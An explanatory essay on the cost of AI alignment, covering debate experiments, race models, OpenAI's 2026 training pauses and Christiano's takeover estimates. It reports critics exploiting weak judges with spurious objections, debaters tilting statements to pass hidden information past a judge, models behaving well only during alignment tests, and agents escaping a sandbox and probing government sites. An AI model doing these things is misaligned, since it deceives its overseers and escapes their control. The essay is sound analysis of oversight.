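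The benefit depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the researchers think such judge-hacking is the default result of debate training. They limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, which can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. When Kenton's team weakened its judge, adding a rebuttal from the solver recovered much of the lost accuracy. Debate may therefore take more compute when the gap between judge and model is wider.

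*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured whether debate helps weaker models label stronger models' answers correctly. A developer could later use such labels as rewards, but the study did not include training with debate. The stronger models answered 976 programming problems or 120 abstract puzzles. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In debate, a critic could agree or object.

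Debate improved the labels for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and made no difference for the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. The judge gpt-oss-20B gained nothing from debate. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had checked answers 67 to 82% of the time without a critic and 16 to 31% of the time with one.

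A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, so the minimal version of debate adds little more than one critic's response to each answer. On the programming problems, giving the baseline a second unopposed defender did not close the gap with debate. The puzzle experiments did not include this control.

Both experiments used tasks with checkable answers so that the researchers could measure accuracy. In a dispute about a flood report, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

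### What could make debate more expensive

Oversight may weaken as the overseer falls further behind the system it oversees. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in ability, but success in all four games declined as the overseen system became stronger. A method with little overhead today could therefore need more rounds or a better judge later.

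A judge's errors can also multiply the mistakes of a model that learns from its verdicts, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run. But in some debate problems that a model could master after d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 10 and k is 20, d × k is 200, ten times the number of wrong verdicts. The researchers also constructed cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the right answers but cooperating debaters can. These are worst cases, but they suggest that developers could lose more from careless judging than they save.

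Even a correct verdict may not be enough for safety. In the protocol described above, the judge tolerates errors smaller than 1/(4d), or about one part in 600 when K is 1. A debater can tilt each statement by less than this and still win, while using the pattern of tilts to convey information unrelated to the question. Holland and colleagues show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose a check for persistent tilts, which gives the judge more work. The small amount of judging required in the theory is therefore enough to get a correct answer, but not to control everything else a debater might be trying to do.

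### Alignment costs as training grows

Stephen McAleer argues that alignment will need computation on the scale of reinforcement learning, a case Noam Brown presented in the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*. A little RLHF at the end of training may not be enough, because the model could learn to recognise alignment exercises and behave well only during them. McAleer wants developers to align models throughout reinforcement learning, using graders trained against a model that is trained to fool them. Training the graders this way requires tasks with known answers, and they might still be unreliable on other tasks.

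If McAleer is right, InstructGPT's 2% is a poor guide to how much computation alignment will need in the future. That amount might have to grow in step with computation for reinforcement learning, which would fail Christiano's strict test. The talk includes no estimate of alignment's share of computation. Brown disagreed with part of the argument and thought smaller, cheaper models might be able to monitor stronger ones, because monitoring is an easier task.

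AI may also reduce the work of finding alignment methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, out of small open models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU. They report that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. Sycophancy was the hardest fault to fix and reward hacking the easiest. The methods also improved results on tests that the agents had not seen.

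The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, though the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher, so using agents could make development much cheaper.

The evidence on performance is less reassuring. The team rejected any method that clearly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, but the tests were so small that a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be noise, but if the training had no real effect and the runs were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The runs shared test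 questions and some starting models, so the true probability is higher, but a real loss in performance still seems likely.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought that version to 65% on an automated audit of the same ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only these ten faults.

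Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only when an agent works for days, because testing each possible fix would take many long runs. Capability research gets feedback more easily, so alignment could fall behind even if each fix takes few resources.

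## Whether the size of the cost decides what developers do

The demand for a low alignment tax rests on an argument about competition, which has four premises:

1. Overseeing a model properly costs performance, money or time.
2. Rival developers can leave the oversight out.
3. Those who leave it out win customers or get ahead.
4. Developers who fall behind drop their own oversight, or lose their place to rivals who never had any.

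If all four conditions hold, only oversight methods that put developers at little disadvantage will survive, but each condition can fail. Human feedback made InstructGPT more useful to customers, so oversight doesn't always reduce performance. A law could stop rivals from leaving oversight out. How much rivals gain by leaving it out depends on what the AI is used for. A developer with a comfortable lead or a strong fear of accidents may accept the disadvantage.

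### How much is too much

Leike argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Companies that build products on a language model can switch suppliers easily, so a developer can lose many customers in the long run over a small difference in price. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose cautious safety measures hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and gained more users, though Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

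Even a developer with no rivals would lose money by releasing a weaker model or releasing it late, because customers would pay less for a weaker model and start paying later for a delayed one.

Leike sets a much higher limit for AI that does alignment research, since it doesn't have to win customers. Suppose the computation for this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount, which brings the total to 11%. In general, if the research costs a share a of the project and the tax is T%, the total is

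a × (1 + T/100).

| Cost of the research before the tax, as a share of the project | With a 100% tax | With a 1,000% tax | With a 10,000% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 101% |
| 5% | 10% | 55% | 505% |

Leike suggests that a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as the project, a tenfold tax would raise that to 11%, and a hundredfold tax would cost as much as the project itself. The hundredfold tax is therefore affordable only if the research was very cheap to begin with. Leike adds that the tax must not rise much from one generation of models to the next. If the tenfold tax doubled each time, the 11% would become 21% and then 41%.

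Researchers might instead need to find one solution that works for AI of any ability. Humanity would then pay for the discovery only once, and the tax would change the outcome only if it made the discovery cost more than people could raise in time.

Current prices leave some room for a high tax. With a 1,000% tax, the research agents that Chen and colleagues tested would cost about $44 an hour, less than a third of the cost of a human researcher. But spending more can't always prevent delay, because a developer can spread ten times as much work over ten times as many chips only if the work divides into parts that can run at once. Leike accepts that delay still matters in alignment research, because if that research falls behind, developers would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be very difficult to coordinate.

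### What Christiano and Alfour expected developers to pay

In December 2022, Christiano and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, discussed how AI companies were likely to behave. Christiano expected 5 to 50% of total investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected 1 to 5%. The 11% in Leike's example is within Christiano's range but above Alfour's.

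Christiano also expected developers to accept some delay. He predicted three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical case among the futures he considered most dangerous. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer delay hard to achieve. Alfour agreed that concern would cause delays, largely because the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, were worried.

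Their deeper disagreement was about what the money would buy. Alfour doubted that funders could recognise useful alignment research, and thought outsiders would struggle to tell it from public relations. If so, a company could spend a large share of its budget on alignment and still build something dangerous.

They also disagreed about what would persuade a company to slow down. Christiano thought the leading companies would be persuaded by experiments in which an AI system behaves well until it is clever enough to disable a deliberately weak overseer, combined with tests suggesting that a real system might manage something similar. Alfour expected people to dismiss such experiments as artificial, and expected a real system to wait until it was likely to succeed.

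### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of the incentives in 2013. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus s is highest builds the first powerful AI, and its s is the probability that this AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

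Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and one leads by Δ. If e is 1, the team behind gains nothing from a rival's safe victory, so it will cut its precautions as far as it must to win. The leader can therefore afford only as much precaution as its lead will cover. With less enmity, the team behind would sometimes rather lose to a careful rival than win carelessly, and the leader can choose

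s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a precaution level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6. The other team could then win only by cutting its own precautions to just under 0.3, and winning that way would be worth slightly less to it than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it gets by losing.

The alignment tax in this model is the capability a team gives up to take full precautions. Suppose enmity is total and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere within some range. If the tax equals the width of that range, the chance of disaster averages 67%. It falls to 42% if the tax is half the width, and to about 10% if it is a tenth. Every reduction in the tax makes the race safer, and there is no threshold below which a method becomes usable.

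Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, better information about capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks. In their model, a single winner gets everything, so it fits a race for a decisive advantage better than a market in which several companies sell AI for decades.

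### What developers gave up in 2026

OpenAI accepted two delays in 2026. On August 18, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability OpenAI classes as critical.

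In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents had again escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, because OpenAI's upgrades after the Hugging Face incident were insufficient. The agents had also probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

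The two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, well short of the three to six months that Christiano had predicted even for subtle risks. The pauses still support his view that evidence of danger can slow a leading developer. But OpenAI was responding to real incidents, not to the kind of laboratory demonstration he and Alfour had debated. Escaped agents can also damage a company's reputation, so pausing may have been partly in OpenAI's commercial interest.

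Some of the costs outlast the pauses. OpenAI will no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). A rival without this rule can train models directly on live websites, which OpenAI would have to simulate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, also argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

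Moonshot, a Chinese developer, accepted a loss of performance when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Removing the material was a precaution against misuse by people, not a form of oversight. The loss was about a tenth, the level that Leike feared might be prohibitive, but it affected a skill most customers probably don't need.

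These decisions show that leading companies will give up some time and capability without waiting for every rival to do the same, but not that a developer would accept the drawbacks of using amplification or debate throughout training. How long they would continue is less clear. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. Apart from these conditions, the clause is close to the argument's fourth premise.

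### Rules that apply to everyone

If one developer's oversight raises its price from $100 to $110, customers can go to a rival that still charges $100. If a rule makes both pay for the oversight, both charge $110 and neither has an advantage. The size of the cost then affects how much AI people buy and how strongly companies lobby against the rule, but not which company wins. This works only if the rule covers every serious competitor and someone can check that they comply.

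OpenAI and its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed rules of this kind in a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They want to set limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, and to require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. They argue that a company holding back alone can lose ground, and say OpenAI's own pause weakened its competitive position. They do not say where the first limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

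OpenAI also published the record of how well its models predict text, partly to help establish a common measure of progress, which a shared limit needs. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, so publishing such information without an enforceable limit could increase the danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in a 2025 book with Nate Soares, calling for an international halt to developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. During a halt, no developer could gain by skipping alignment, however large its cost.

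Existing international commitments are much weaker. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signatories promised outside testing where appropriate and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Ten days later, President Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation, though he said AI's dangers needed careful management.

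Opinions differ on how much depends on such agreements. In an online discussion of amplification, one participant gave about a 50% chance that "we'd be fine" without any coordination. Another asked whether this included misuse of AI and whether "fine" meant survival or something better. The commenter who had estimated that amplification would probably take many times as long as unrestricted training thought governance would be necessary, and suggested the world might have to stop letting anyone with $10 million buy millions of hours of GPU time.

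Uncertainty about the tax also makes rules harder to pass. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that a failed research project could mean the problem is too hard, the approach is wrong, or the researchers started too early. Optimists could then stay optimistic until it was too late to prepare.

### Methods that pay for themselves

Developers will adopt a method with a negative alignment tax out of self-interest. But by making AI more useful and profitable, the method may also attract investment and bring dangerous systems sooner. Most of the dispute about this danger concerns RLHF.

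Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. Many researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so few took an interest in the problems that would follow. RLHF showed that such training could work, and debate and recursive reward modelling build on it.

Christiano thought RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He argued that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable enough. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

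He also argued that holding RLHF back would have delayed progress only temporarily, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested faster once they noticed their mistake. He expected researchers to do most of the useful safety work once they had systems close to being dangerous, so he thought delays long before then would be worth less.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic believed that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, equivalent in effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Others attributed ChatGPT's success to its free and convenient chat interface or improvements in the underlying model. The critic replied by pointing to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without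 RLHF and which the critic considered commercially unviable.

The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%. A reply estimated that this would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought money drawn in by ChatGPT might matter three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI. If the effect is proportional, the speedup would be three to ten weeks. For comparison, OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 delayed some of one company's work by less than four weeks.

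Another critic challenged the defence, arguing that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, alignment researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, the researchers were responsible for the acceleration. The reply was that doing something sooner and differently still matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The answer then depends on how large the harm and benefits are, and all the estimates are guesses. A few weeks' acceleration could be worth accepting to make debate and recursive reward modelling possible, but only if those methods go on to reduce the danger.

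Other alignment researchers have argued for actively seeking negative taxes. They consider the commercial pull towards more powerful AI too strong to resist, so they want safety methods that even a purely profit-seeking company could not afford to leave out. Critics raised several objections:

- **RLHF combines two aims.** People reward a model both for being helpful and for refusing harmful requests. Training it only to be helpful might make it more useful still, so the part that provides safety could have a positive tax.
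- **Money has other uses.** If a company knows a cheaper way to gain the same ability, choosing the safety method still costs it something.
- **Dangerous AI may remain easier to build.** Alignment research can improve today's models on average while a safe version of the most powerful AI stays much harder to build than a dangerous one.
- **Better training helps people with bad aims too.** A developer can use RLHF to train a model that detects spam or one that writes more convincing spam, and the critic who gave this example thought the second was easier.

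The advocates accepted that the third objection was logically sound, but still thought such methods would move developers toward safer choices. The objection also applies to the Google DeepMind experiment. Debate's advantage over an unaided AI judge in that experiment gives developers a reason to use debate on similar tasks, but does not show that debate would keep a much more capable system safe.

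### Christiano's view in late 2026

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano meant a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people are as powerless to stop them as one person would be against the US military.

In an interview published on November 16, Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher than 10% if developers went full speed ahead (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. He put the three-year risk of takeover near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI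 Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If a company slowed down for safety while its security was weak, an adversary could steal its models or methods and overtake it. Better security would therefore let a company slow down later with less risk of being overtaken, whatever alignment method it used.

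Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected the repairs to take months, possibly six to twelve, which is no longer than the delays he had thought achievable in 2022. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

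A pause would not solve the alignment problem. Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help with the next few generations of models, but he told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes AI systems will find a solution themselves as they take over more of AI research. Leike would accept a very high alignment tax for this kind of work.
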